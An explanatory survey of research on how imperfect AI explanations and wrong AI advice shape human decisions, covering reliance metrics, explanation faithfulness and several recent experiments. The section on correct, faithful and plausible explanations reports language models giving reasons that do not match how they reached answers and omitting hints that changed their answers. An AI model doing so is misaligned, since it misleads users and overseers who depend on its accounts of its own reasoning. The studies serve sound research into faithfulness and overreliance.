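# How imperfect AI explanations and predictions shape human decisions

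## What can be wrong in an AI's advice, and what counts as relying on it too much?

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system suggests an answer and a person makes the final decision. Radiologists use such systems to read scans, lenders to assess loan applications, and amateur naturalists to identify animals from photographs. The system's answer, called its advice, may be a diagnosis, a label or a verdict. Many systems also give an explanation, which is anything they show in support of the advice. Designers hope explanations will help people follow good advice and reject bad advice, but both the advice and the explanation can be wrong. Research on the effects of these errors comes mostly from psychology and human–computer interaction.

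### A warbler and three pictures

An AI system's advice can include a label and an explanation, each of which can be right or wrong, giving four combinations. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops such explanations. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that includes a case where only the label is right. A birdwatcher names the species in a photograph, then sees the system's label, Nashville Warbler, and its explanation, the three pictures it ranks as most similar. The label is correct, but the pictures, which carry no names, show a Painted Bunting, a Yellow-breasted Chat and an American Redstart.

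| | Explanation fits the label | Explanation does not fit the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Label right** | A Magnolia Warbler, with three pictures of Magnolia Warblers | A Nashville Warbler, with pictures of three other species |
| **Label wrong** | A Tennessee Warbler under the label "Orange-crowned Warbler", with three pictures of Orange-crowned Warblers (hypothetical) | A Tennessee Warbler under the label "Orange-crowned Warbler", with three pictures of Tennessee Warblers |

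An imperfect explanation is factually wrong or does not fit the advice it accompanies, whether or not the advice is right. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) introduced this idea in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, pointing out that most earlier experiments had varied only whether the advice was correct.

In the bottom row of the table, the label is wrong, so an explanation counts as "correct" when it supports the mistake. Three Orange-crowned Warblers are a correct explanation because they match the label, while three Tennessee Warblers are an incorrect one even though they show the right bird. A birdwatcher who checks only whether the pictures match the label will be reassured by the first set and usefully warned by the second.

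### How systems produce explanations

Similar pictures are one of three common kinds of explanation. The other two are highlighted features and written reasons.

Some explanations highlight the parts of a case that most influenced the AI's answer, using a heat map over a photograph or coloured words in a text. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, rely on a second, much simpler model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this model learns to reproduce the complex model's answers on similar cases. For a photograph, the method might grey out different patches, record the label each time, and use the simple model to identify which patches mattered. If the simple model is a poor copy, the highlights are wrong. Even accurate highlights can be of little use, because a heat map shows where the evidence was but not what it was. In *Help Me Help the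 AI* (2022), users of bird-identification software tried four types of explanation and complained that some were too coarse to be informative. One said that "very few bird species are differentiated based on their feet."

To find similar examples, the system in the warbler experiment searched its training set, the labelled photographs it had learned from, and returned the three nearest images. These images may show other species, as they did for the Nashville Warbler. They may also resemble the photograph for reasons unrelated to the bird, such as a similar branch or sky. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that novices may struggle with similar examples because they now have several birds to tell apart.

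Written reasons are sentences produced by a text-generating model. For the birds, such a model wrote short descriptions of visible features, one of which wrongly gave the Cerulean Warbler a grey head. The researchers labelled the descriptions right or wrong by checking them against the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's online bird guide, and dropped cases they could not agree on. In a chatbot, the same language model writes both the answer and the reasons. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes these "self-explanations" as attractive because they are easy to obtain, are written in ordinary language, and often convince users. A convincing reason may still be false, or may have played no part in producing the answer.

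### Correct, faithful and plausible

Studies often fail to separate those last two faults. An explanation that mentions a Cerulean Warbler's grey head is factually correct if the bird has one, and faithful if head colour played any part in the system's choice of label. Its plausibility is how convincing the reader finds it. Morrison and colleagues themselves class faithfulness under imperfect explanation and treat it as a scale of partial correctness, although a sentence can be entirely true of the bird and still misdescribe how the system chose the label.

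An AI's explanation can be factually correct but unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by Anthropic, the company that develops the language model Claude, traces some of Claude's internal computations as it adds 36 and 59. Two paths ran in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other fixing its last digit. But when the researchers asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That method does give 95, so almost any reader would accept the explanation. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to learn to add without such a guide. Harder problems gave similar results. When computing the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes reported a calculation that the researchers could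 find no trace of. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

Tracing a model's computations is slow, so most tests of faithfulness look at behaviour. One approach is to plant an influence and check whether the model's stated reasons mention it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, added hints to 498 multiple-choice questions, such as a suggestion that the user favours a certain answer, and gave them to 12 language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. A simple keyword count found acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers, which are what most users read. Young takes this gap as a sign that models suppress the admission,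 but a short answer also has less room for it, so the gap alone doesn't establish suppression. The rates also depend on the scoring method, as three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall figures that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Mayne and colleagues started from a more generous idea, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the system will do next. Their observers were five other language models. Each saw a case, such as a patient's profile, with the tested model's answer, and predicted its answer for a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

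(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score would be 9 ÷ 30, or 30%. Scores across 18 leading models ranged from 11% to 37%, so the stated reasons contained information about how the models decide. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men.

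*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that a model's explanations also made people more accurate and more confident in predicting its answers, though the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the questions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers and different reasons when asked the same question again. In a behavioural test, a single mismatch between a model's stated reason and its behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the reason is unfaithful.

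It can be hard to tell which steps in a model's reasoning affected its answer, even when the reasoning is long and readable. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step in a mathematical solution mattered by having the model finish the problem many times from just before the step and from just after it. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark did not change the chance of the model reaching its eventual answer, but the second, nearly identical in tone, raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Other language models that read the text, which is all a person would have to go on, could pick out the important steps only somewhat better than a simple baseline.

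### From cockpits to chatbots

The study of misplaced deference to machines began with industrial plants and aircraft. In 1983 the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", a paper about the people who supervise automated processes. She argued that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who then spends the day on tiring monitoring and loses practice at the manual task. The operator must still take over on the rare occasions when the automation fails, and therefore needs more training than before.

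Aviation researchers use the term automation bias for the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over contrary information. It leads to errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a fault because no alarm sounded. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine did so, though in interviews the same pilots insisted that they would only have reduced the engine to idle. Experiments that show people wrong AI labels test for errors of commission.

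People can also rely on AI too little. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, trace the present vocabulary to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 distinguished "misuse" of automation, meaning too much reliance, from "disuse", meaning too little. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to use algorithms, even accurate ones.

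### Reliance, trust and what is appropriate

A person relies on AI advice when they let it determine their decision. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. These terms describe behaviour, so a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole has overrelied, regardless of what they think of the tool.

Trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Trust and reliance often go together, but *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who distrusts the adviser and still concludes that the advice is the best option available. Someone can also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular suggestion, or rely on advice without trusting it, just to save time. A questionnaire about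 trust therefore cannot replace a record of decisions, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) emphasize in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, their review of 22 experiments.

Appropriate reliance is usually defined case by case, as following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives this as one common definition and adds that the literature has not defined the term well. But nobody knows at the time which advice is wrong. Spitzer and colleagues drew on a set of 1,864 photographs, of which the bird model labelled 1,609 (about 86%) correctly. A novice who cannot tell one warbler from another would do well to accept every label, but the case-by-case definition would count accepting the 255 wrong ones as overreliance.

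Some researchers therefore compare the system with the person. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) consider it appropriate to rely on a system where it is more accurate than humans, though they too would ideally have people reject its advice whenever it is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues trace the disagreement to the kind of error the system makes. If its errors are random, nobody can spot them, so the best policy is to follow whichever of the two is right more often. If the errors have a pattern, a person may learn to recognise it, so judging each case makes sense. Most experiments use the case-by-case definition, which is easy to score. A high rate of overreliance in these experiments means that people often followed wrong advice, not necessarily that they were careless. This measure does not work for much of what people ask chatbots because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, a language model's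 output may be partly right or may concern a personal choice with no agreed answer.

### Answer, advice, answer

The standard experiment avoids such questions by using cases with a known answer. Its design comes from research on human advice, where psychologists call the person who decides the "judge" and the source of advice the "advisor". The participant first answers alone, then sees the system's advice, with or without an explanation, and either keeps or changes the answer. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used some version of this sequence. Four showed the advice from the start, some of them in papers that used both designs.

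A person's first answer, given before they see the AI's advice, helps show whether the advice influenced them. If a birdwatcher's final answer matches the AI's correct label, the label may have changed the birdwatcher's mind, or the birdwatcher may have known the species all along. A shared mistake is ambiguous in the same way, and Schemmer and colleagues stress that it matters ethically whether the AI led someone to abandon a right answer or only failed to correct a wrong one.

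Since the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, eight sequences are possible. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which the advice confirms the first answer, because they do not show whom the person relied on. In the other four, the person and the AI disagree, and switching to the AI's answer helps if the AI was right and does harm if the person was. Spitzer and colleagues then split every sequence by whether the explanation was right or wrong. This lets an experimenter compare how often people abandon a right answer for the same kind of wrong label when the explanatory pictures beside it fit and when they do not.

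## How do researchers measure reliance and overreliance?

The answer–advice–answer experiment records the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer. Researchers score these records in several ways, and the same behaviour can count as overreliance on one score and underreliance on another. In an invented example with 100 yes-or-no cases, the person's first answer is right in 60 and the AI's advice is right in 80.

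| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person first right** | 50 cases | 10 cases; the person keeps the right answer in 4 |
| **Person first wrong** | 30 cases; the person switches to the right answer in 21 | 10 cases |

If the person never changes an answer that the AI has confirmed, the final answers are right in 50 + 21 + 4 = 75 cases. The person would have got 60 right alone, 80 by always following the AI, and 90 by picking the right side in every disagreement.

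### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The simplest score is the agreement rate:

agreement rate = final answers that match the advice ÷ all cases

In the example, the person ends up agreeing with the AI in 87 cases. But in 60 of those, the two agreed from the start, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) stresses that such agreement is not evidence of reliance.

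A high agreement rate is also a poor indicator of decision quality. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) considers ten yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right in seven. Someone who accepts seven recommendations and overrides three has an agreement rate of 70%. Their accuracy is 100% if they override the three wrong recommendations, but 40% if they override three right ones.

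The switching rate leaves out the cases of initial agreement:

switching rate = switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases of initial disagreement

The person in the example switches in 21 cases where the AI is right and 6 where it is wrong, so the rate is 27 ÷ 40, or 67.5%. The rate covers only cases in which the advice could have changed the answer, but it counts good and bad switches alike. With the same 27 switches, the person could have finished with anywhere from 67 to 87 right answers.

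For numerical estimates, such as the price of a house, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Psychologists measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

If someone first values a house at £300,000, the AI says £400,000 and the person settles on £350,000, the weight is 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. A weight of 0.5 is ideal if the house sells for £350,000 but harmful if it sells for £300,000, so researchers also need the true price to interpret this score. Because the formula uses absolute values, it ignores the direction of the change, and someone who dropped to £250,000 after seeing the advice would also score 0.5. When the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero.

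### RAIR and RSR

Schemmer and colleagues brought correctness into the score by splitting the disagreements in two. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the reverse:

RAIR = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

RSR = right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

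The person in the example has a RAIR of 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70 and an RSR of 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40. Perfect judgement would give 1 on both. Schemmer and colleagues regard this as a theoretical ideal because some of an AI's errors are random.

RAIR and RSR need to be read together. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included similar examples gave a RAIR 0.3% to 32.9% higher than highlighted features did, but an RSR 1.0% to 24.6% lower than no explanation did. These confidence intervals are wide, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain. Still, reporting only RAIR would have made the examples look purely beneficial.

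RAIR and RSR still leave out 60 of the 100 cases. This is reasonable for most of them, but in the ten where the person and the AI made the same mistake, the AI may have done harm by confirming an answer that the person would otherwise have reconsidered. Schemmer and colleagues also exclude the rare case in which the AI confirms a person's wrong answer and the person then finds the right one. They agree that such cases affect how well the person and the AI perform together, but do not count them as reliance.

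Both scores also require a first answer, and asking for one may change the behaviour under study. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may anchor on what they have just said, and that many real decisions begin with the AI's recommendation already on the screen. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares people who saw the advice with a control group who did not, so it needs no first answer. Suppose the control group performs like the person's first answers in the example. Where the AI is right, the control group gets 50 of 80 cases right and the advised group gets 71. The advised group gains 21 out of a possible 30, or 0.70, the same as RAIR. This method measures the average tendency to accept advice, but it cannot show which individuals changed their minds.

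### Adding the explanation

Spitzer and colleagues calculate RAIR and RSR once for cases with correct explanations and once for cases with incorrect ones, and call the differences the Deception of Reliance (DoR):

DoR for RAIR = RAIR with correct explanations − RAIR with incorrect explanations

DoR for RSR = RSR with correct explanations − RSR with incorrect explanations

A positive value means that incorrect explanations misled people more than correct ones did, and a negative value means the opposite. A negative value is possible because a "correct" explanation can support a wrong label, as the three Orange-crowned Warblers did.

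The two differences can be combined into one distance:

combined DoR = √[(DoR for RAIR)² + (DoR for RSR)²]

Suppose RAIR is 0.75 with correct explanations and 0.65 with incorrect ones, while RSR is 0.35 with correct explanations and 0.45 with incorrect ones. The differences are 0.10 and −0.10, and the distance is about 0.14. Here, correct explanations made both right and wrong advice more persuasive than incorrect explanations did. But the distance would also be 0.14 if incorrect explanations had lowered both scores by 0.10, which would be a different problem with a different remedy. The two separate differences are therefore more informative than the distance.

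These measures can also be based on very few cases. Each participant in the bird experiment saw three pictures for each combination of correct or incorrect label and correct or incorrect explanation. An individual's RSR with incorrect explanations therefore depends on three pictures at most, and on none if the participant initially misidentified all three. RSR makes more sense for groups than for individuals.

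### Telling good advice from bad, or just agreeing more

Someone can raise their RAIR by accepting more advice, even if their judgement is no better. Signal detection theory, a psychological account of how people pick out a signal from noise, separates better judgement from a greater tendency to accept advice. *Beyond AI advice* counts accepting right advice as a "hit" and accepting wrong advice as a "false alarm". In a yes-or-no task with a recorded first answer, the hit rate is RAIR and the false-alarm rate is 1 − RSR. In the example, they are 0.70 and 0.60.

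Two formulas turn these rates into a measure of discrimination, d′, and a measure of general readiness to accept advice, c:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. The person in the example has a d′ of 0.52 − 0.25 = 0.27. Someone who accepted 84% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice would have a d′ of about 2, and someone who could not tell right advice from wrong would have a d′ of 0. The person's c is about −0.39, which means they lean towards accepting advice. So most of their RAIR of 0.70 comes from a general willingness to switch.

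*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the same formulas to people checking AI-assisted work. It counts a corrected error as the hit, which leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c. It also shows how to judge whether someone's readiness to accept is reasonable, by calculating how strong the signs of an error should be before the person intervenes:

threshold = (chance the advice is right ÷ chance it is wrong) × (stakes when it is right ÷ stakes when it is wrong)

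When the advice is right, the stakes are the benefit of leaving it alone plus the harm of wrongly changing it. When it is wrong, they are the benefit of catching the error plus the harm of missing it. In the example's 40 disagreements, the AI is right three times as often as it is wrong, so with equal stakes the person should override it only on evidence at least three times as likely to appear when the advice is wrong as when it is right. If the stakes are three times as high when the advice is wrong, as they might be in medical screening, that threshold falls to one. On this view, overreliance is "a criterion too lenient for the stakes", so the same behaviour could be sensible when naming birds and negligent when reading scans.

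A test with only a few errors often produces rates of exactly 0 or 1, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, so someone who catches all three errors gets a hit rate of 3.5 ÷ 4, or 0.875. Corrected scores from such short tests are still rough, and the paper recommends estimating d′ across several of them.

Researchers need to measure reliance on right and wrong advice separately because, when an AI is usually right, people can raise a combined score just by agreeing with it more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The effect of explanations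 on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against reading the gain as a sign that people had become better at telling the two apart.

### How much to rely, and when

Signal detection describes the two weaknesses but does not show how many good decisions each one prevents. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure both by their effect on the final score. They started from a puzzle in earlier experiments. People with AI advice often did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more, yet researchers usually attributed the poor results to people accepting wrong advice.

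Their framework compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's advice, and must choose between the two answers. It uses four scores, shown here with their values in the 100-case example:

- The baseline is the score from always following whichever of the two is better overall. Here that is the AI, with 80.
- The benchmark is the best score the ideal decision-maker could reach by choosing case by case. With perfect discrimination this is 90.
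- The constrained benchmark is the best score for someone who follows the AI in exactly as many disagreements as the person did. With 27 switches, the ideal decision-maker would follow the AI in 27 of the 30 cases where it alone is right and keep the first answer in the other 13, scoring 50 + 27 + 10 = 87.
- The actual score is 75.

The first gap, from 90 to 87, is what the person loses by switching too seldom overall. The second, from 87 to 75, is what the person loses by switching in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide each gap by the most that combining the two could add to the baseline:

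reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline) = 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline) = 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2

The total is above 1 because the person did worse than the baseline. Most of this loss would remain if an intervention changed only how often the person followed the AI.

Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in real data when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI of similar ability. Explanations had not improved results, and Bansal and colleagues suggested overreliance as the reason. Participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment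 on fake hotel reviews, where the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers. That experiment was therefore a weak test of whether people add anything to an AI.

The benchmark is the framework's weak point. When every case is a different text, researchers cannot observe how often the AI is right on cases just like it. The main reanalysis therefore assumes that the right choice is fully knowable from each case, the same assumption behind the figure of 90 in the example. This can overstate how much discrimination loss a real person could avoid. The paper's second analysis, which groups similar cases together, uses a more cautious benchmark and leads to the same conclusions.

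### One record, several kinds of overreliance

Definitions of overreliance differ in what they count and what they divide by. The example gives these results:

| What counts as overreliance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with wrong advice, out of all wrong advice | 16 ÷ 20 | 80% |
| Right answers abandoned, out of cases where only the person was first right | 6 ÷ 10 | 60% |
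| Right answers abandoned, out of all initial disagreements | 6 ÷ 40 | 15% |
| An agreement rate above the AI's accuracy | 87% against 80% | Overreliance |
| A switching rate above the ideal decision-maker's | 67.5% against 75% | Underreliance |

The first definition, the traditional one, includes the ten shared mistakes, which the person would have made anyway. The second follows Schemmer and colleagues and equals 1 − RSR. The third comes from Raees and Papangelis's review. Its denominator includes the cases where only the AI was right, so the rate falls when people start out with more mistakes that the AI doesn't make, even if they abandon right answers just as readily. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest the fourth, which concerns the overall amount of agreement, and Guo and colleagues suggest the fifth. Readers therefore can't compare overreliance rates from different papers without checking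 the denominators.

Like the novice who cannot tell one warbler from another, a person can score badly on the first three definitions while following a sensible policy. In the example's disagreements the AI is right three times out of four, so if the person cannot tell when it is wrong, the best policy is always to follow it. That yields 80 right answers instead of 75, but the person now abandons every right answer the AI contradicts, and scores 100% on the first two definitions. Schoeffer and colleagues state the general rule for yes-or-no decisions. If people accept a share A of the advice, without being able to tell good from bad, and the AI is right with probability p, then:

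expected accuracy = A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p)

If a person choosing between two options accepts advice at random from an AI that is right 70% of the time, accepting 70% of the advice gives 58% accuracy on average, and accepting all of it gives 70%. Whenever the AI is right more than half the time, accepting more of its advice at random raises the person's expected accuracy, but never above the AI's.

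Experiments can make this policy look worse than it would be in ordinary use, because researchers often include more errors than the AI would normally make. Schemmer and colleagues used a system that judged 86% of hotel reviews correctly, but chose test reviews so that it was right on half of them. They gave participants a general idea of how the AI worked, but didn't tell them its accuracy or give feedback during the test. Spitzer and colleagues showed each birdwatcher six correct labels and six incorrect ones. Balanced sets give researchers enough errors to study, but participants who reasonably expected the tool to be right most of the time had little chance to learn that it wasn't.

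### Do trust questionnaires predict behaviour?

Trust ratings are easier to collect than first and final answers, but they predict behaviour poorly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their trust in an AI system and their intention to rely on it. These ratings had a correlation of 0.425 with how often participants followed the system's recommendations, accounting for about 18% of the variation in that behaviour. Their correlation with use of the AI's explanations was weaker, at 0.26, or about 7% of the variation. People who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the system less.

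Groups can also report similar trust but behave differently. Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge hotel reviews, then to rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. Those who saw only the AI's advice had an average trust of 4.45 and a RAIR of 29.59%. Those who also saw highlighted words had an average trust of 4.40 and a RAIR of 38.87%. A trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the difference in RAIR. Because this compares groups, trust and switching could still be linked within each group.

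### What the 2026 review of measures found

Raees and Papangelis selected 22 papers that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour from 729 search results, most published between 2023 and 2025. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions and 13 reported some form of overreliance. Ten used relative AI reliance (RAIR) and nine used relative self-reliance (RSR), while agreement, switching and underreliance each appeared in eight. Only one used the weight of advice. The review excluded papers that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching, so the field probably uses those coarser measures more often than these counts suggest.

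The reviewed papers took three approaches to reliance. Ten used what the review calls the traditional view, which covers only the advice and the final answer, and ten followed Schemmer and colleagues. The other two used a dominance view, which concerns whether the technology dominates the person, for better or worse. These approaches can give the same event opposite-sounding names. When someone corrects a mistake by adopting right advice, Schemmer and colleagues call it correct AI reliance, but under the dominance view it is "beneficial over-reliance".

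Raees and Papangelis found no consensus on which measures to use, and recommend standard ones. They also think the field has paid too little attention to underreliance. In the 100-case example, underreliance causes nine wrong answers, while abandoning right answers causes six. Even with standard measures, the design of the experiments would limit how far their results generalize. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay participants or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Most treated each decision as a separate event, so they do not show how reliance changes as people gain experience with a system.

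## How often do people follow wrong predictions, and why?

In recent experiments, people followed wrong AI advice between about a quarter and about four-fifths of the time. The rates differ partly because experimenters counted differently, and partly because some experiments required people to answer before they saw the advice.

### A chatbot that was secretly right or wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, report the highest rate of following wrong predictions. Across three experiments, they gave 1,372 people seven short reasoning problems, each with an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. Participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o or ignore it. Hidden instructions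 randomly made the chatbot give either the right answer or the intuitive wrong one, with a short rationale.

In the first experiment, the 121 people who worked alone averaged 45.8% accuracy. The 238 who had the chatbot averaged 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, a gain of 25 points and a loss of 14 (15 in the abstract). These averages understate the effect on people who opened the chat, because they include cases in which people never opened it, nearly half of the total. In the second experiment, people who had no time limit and opened the chat at least twice got 80.0% of problems right when the chatbot was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. The chatbot's accuracy made no clear difference for people who opened the chat once or never.

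When people opened the AI chat, they followed 73.2% of its wrong answers across all three experiments and 79.8% in the first experiment alone. Press accounts cite one figure or the other, and both are in the paper. The pooled figure is lower partly because it includes people who were paid for right answers and got feedback after each problem. Across all three experiments, people rejected another 19.7% of the wrong answers and solved the problem themselves, and rejected the remaining 7.1% but still got the problem wrong. In the first experiment, they followed 92.7% of the chat's right answers.

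Both figures overstate how many people the chatbot misled. People working alone got more than half of the problems wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the intuitive one, so many of those who "followed" it would have given it anyway. Shaw and Nave did not ask for a first answer, so their rate counts any final agreement with wrong advice, which is the broadest definition of overreliance. The drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm done by the chatbot's wrong answers. Von Felten and colleagues did ask for a first answer, in a medical task, and found that people switched from a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one in 42% of cases with one AI system and 25% with another.

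### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each problem. On a problem without the chatbot, the limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. The limit did not make people use the chatbot more often, and they followed its wrong answers at about the same rate, 72.3% against 74.6% without a limit. Under time pressure, people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71.3% of problems right when it was right, more than double the unaided rate, and 12.1% when it was wrong.

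In the third experiment, 238 of 450 people earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right.

| | Accuracy without the chatbot | Accuracy when the chatbot was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Wrong answers followed, if people opened the chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 79.8% |
| **Third experiment, no payment or feedback** | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 80.0% |
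| **Third experiment, payment and feedback** | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 57.7% |

Payment and feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong answers from 20.0% to 42.3%, but they raised unaided accuracy by even more percentage points. Compared with working unaided, wrong chatbot answers lowered accuracy by 12 points without payment and feedback, and by 19 points with them. This comparison is rough because the unaided figures come from a single problem per person. Participants got both payment and feedback or neither, so their effects can't be separated.

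### Giving up "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) took as their main outcome whether people would prefer to give no answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They picked details that online text rarely mentions, so that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would invent answers. Participants could always decline to answer.

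In some conditions, people earned $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives the share of questions on which people declined.

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Study 1a**, live AI on request | 36% | 6% |
| **Study 1b**, recorded AI answers on request | 44% | 3% |
| **Study 2**, no stakes | 17% | 1% |
| **Study 2**, stakes | 21% | 2% |
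| **Study 3**, no stakes | 32% | 2% |
| **Study 3**, stakes, with a reminder at each question | 41% | 8% |
| **Study 4**, AI answer always on screen, no stakes | 35% | 1% |
| **Study 4**, AI answer always on screen, stakes | 39% | 7% |

Study 1b repeated Study 1a with recorded answers because the live AI had failed to respond to about 10% of requests. Study 2 also asked people how confident they were. Without stakes, access to AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100, while the share of right answers fell from 28% to 10%. With stakes, that share fell from 33% to 17%. At the stated rates, this implies an average loss over six questions of about 8 cents without AI and about 38 cents with it.

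Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI would weaken the effect of stakes on people's willingness to decline, but it did not measurably do so in any of the three experiments that tested this. When people could choose whether to consult the AI, stakes made them consult it less often. In Study 3, they consulted it on an average of 4.53 of the six questions with stakes and 5.27 without. People with AI also got more answers right when money was involved.

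### Was it sensible to follow the AI?

Copying an AI that is usually right can be sensible, as it was for the novice birdwatcher. But Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions on which the AI's advice was nearly always wrong, so its reliability cannot explain why people used it. People with AI gave more answers than people without it, but fewer right ones, so the advice must have replaced some right answers that people knew or could have reached.

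Participants' expectations might explain why they followed the AI's wrong answers. They did not know that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the AI, and someone who expects a chatbot to know about films has a reason to accept what it tells them. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. People with AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5, so although they were too confident, answering made sense for most of them given what they believed.

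The experiments provide little evidence of how often this happens in everyday use. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same questions, all three got the hardest one wrong, about a car in an Italian comedy, but were often right on the others. With one of those models, people could have answered more questions correctly by saying "I don't know" less often. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when the AI is usually right. With six questions, people also had little chance to learn that the AI in the experiments was unreliable.

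### People who prefer a human adviser

Preferring human advice may not protect people from following a wrong AI. In investment experiments that City St George's, University of London, reported in 2026, AI advice influenced people about as much even when they had said they preferred a human adviser. Musso and Kappes (2023), who had used a similar design at the same university, asked 716 people which kind of adviser they preferred, then gave them AI or human advice over 26 or 32 rounds of an investment game in which good choices paid more.

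*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found an even wider gap between preference and behaviour. In three experiments with 1,176 people, participants followed investment recommendations more often when they came from ChatGPT than when they came from a financial professional, yet most picked the professional when they could choose their adviser. People's preferences about AI advisers are therefore a poor guide to how far wrong AI advice could mislead them.

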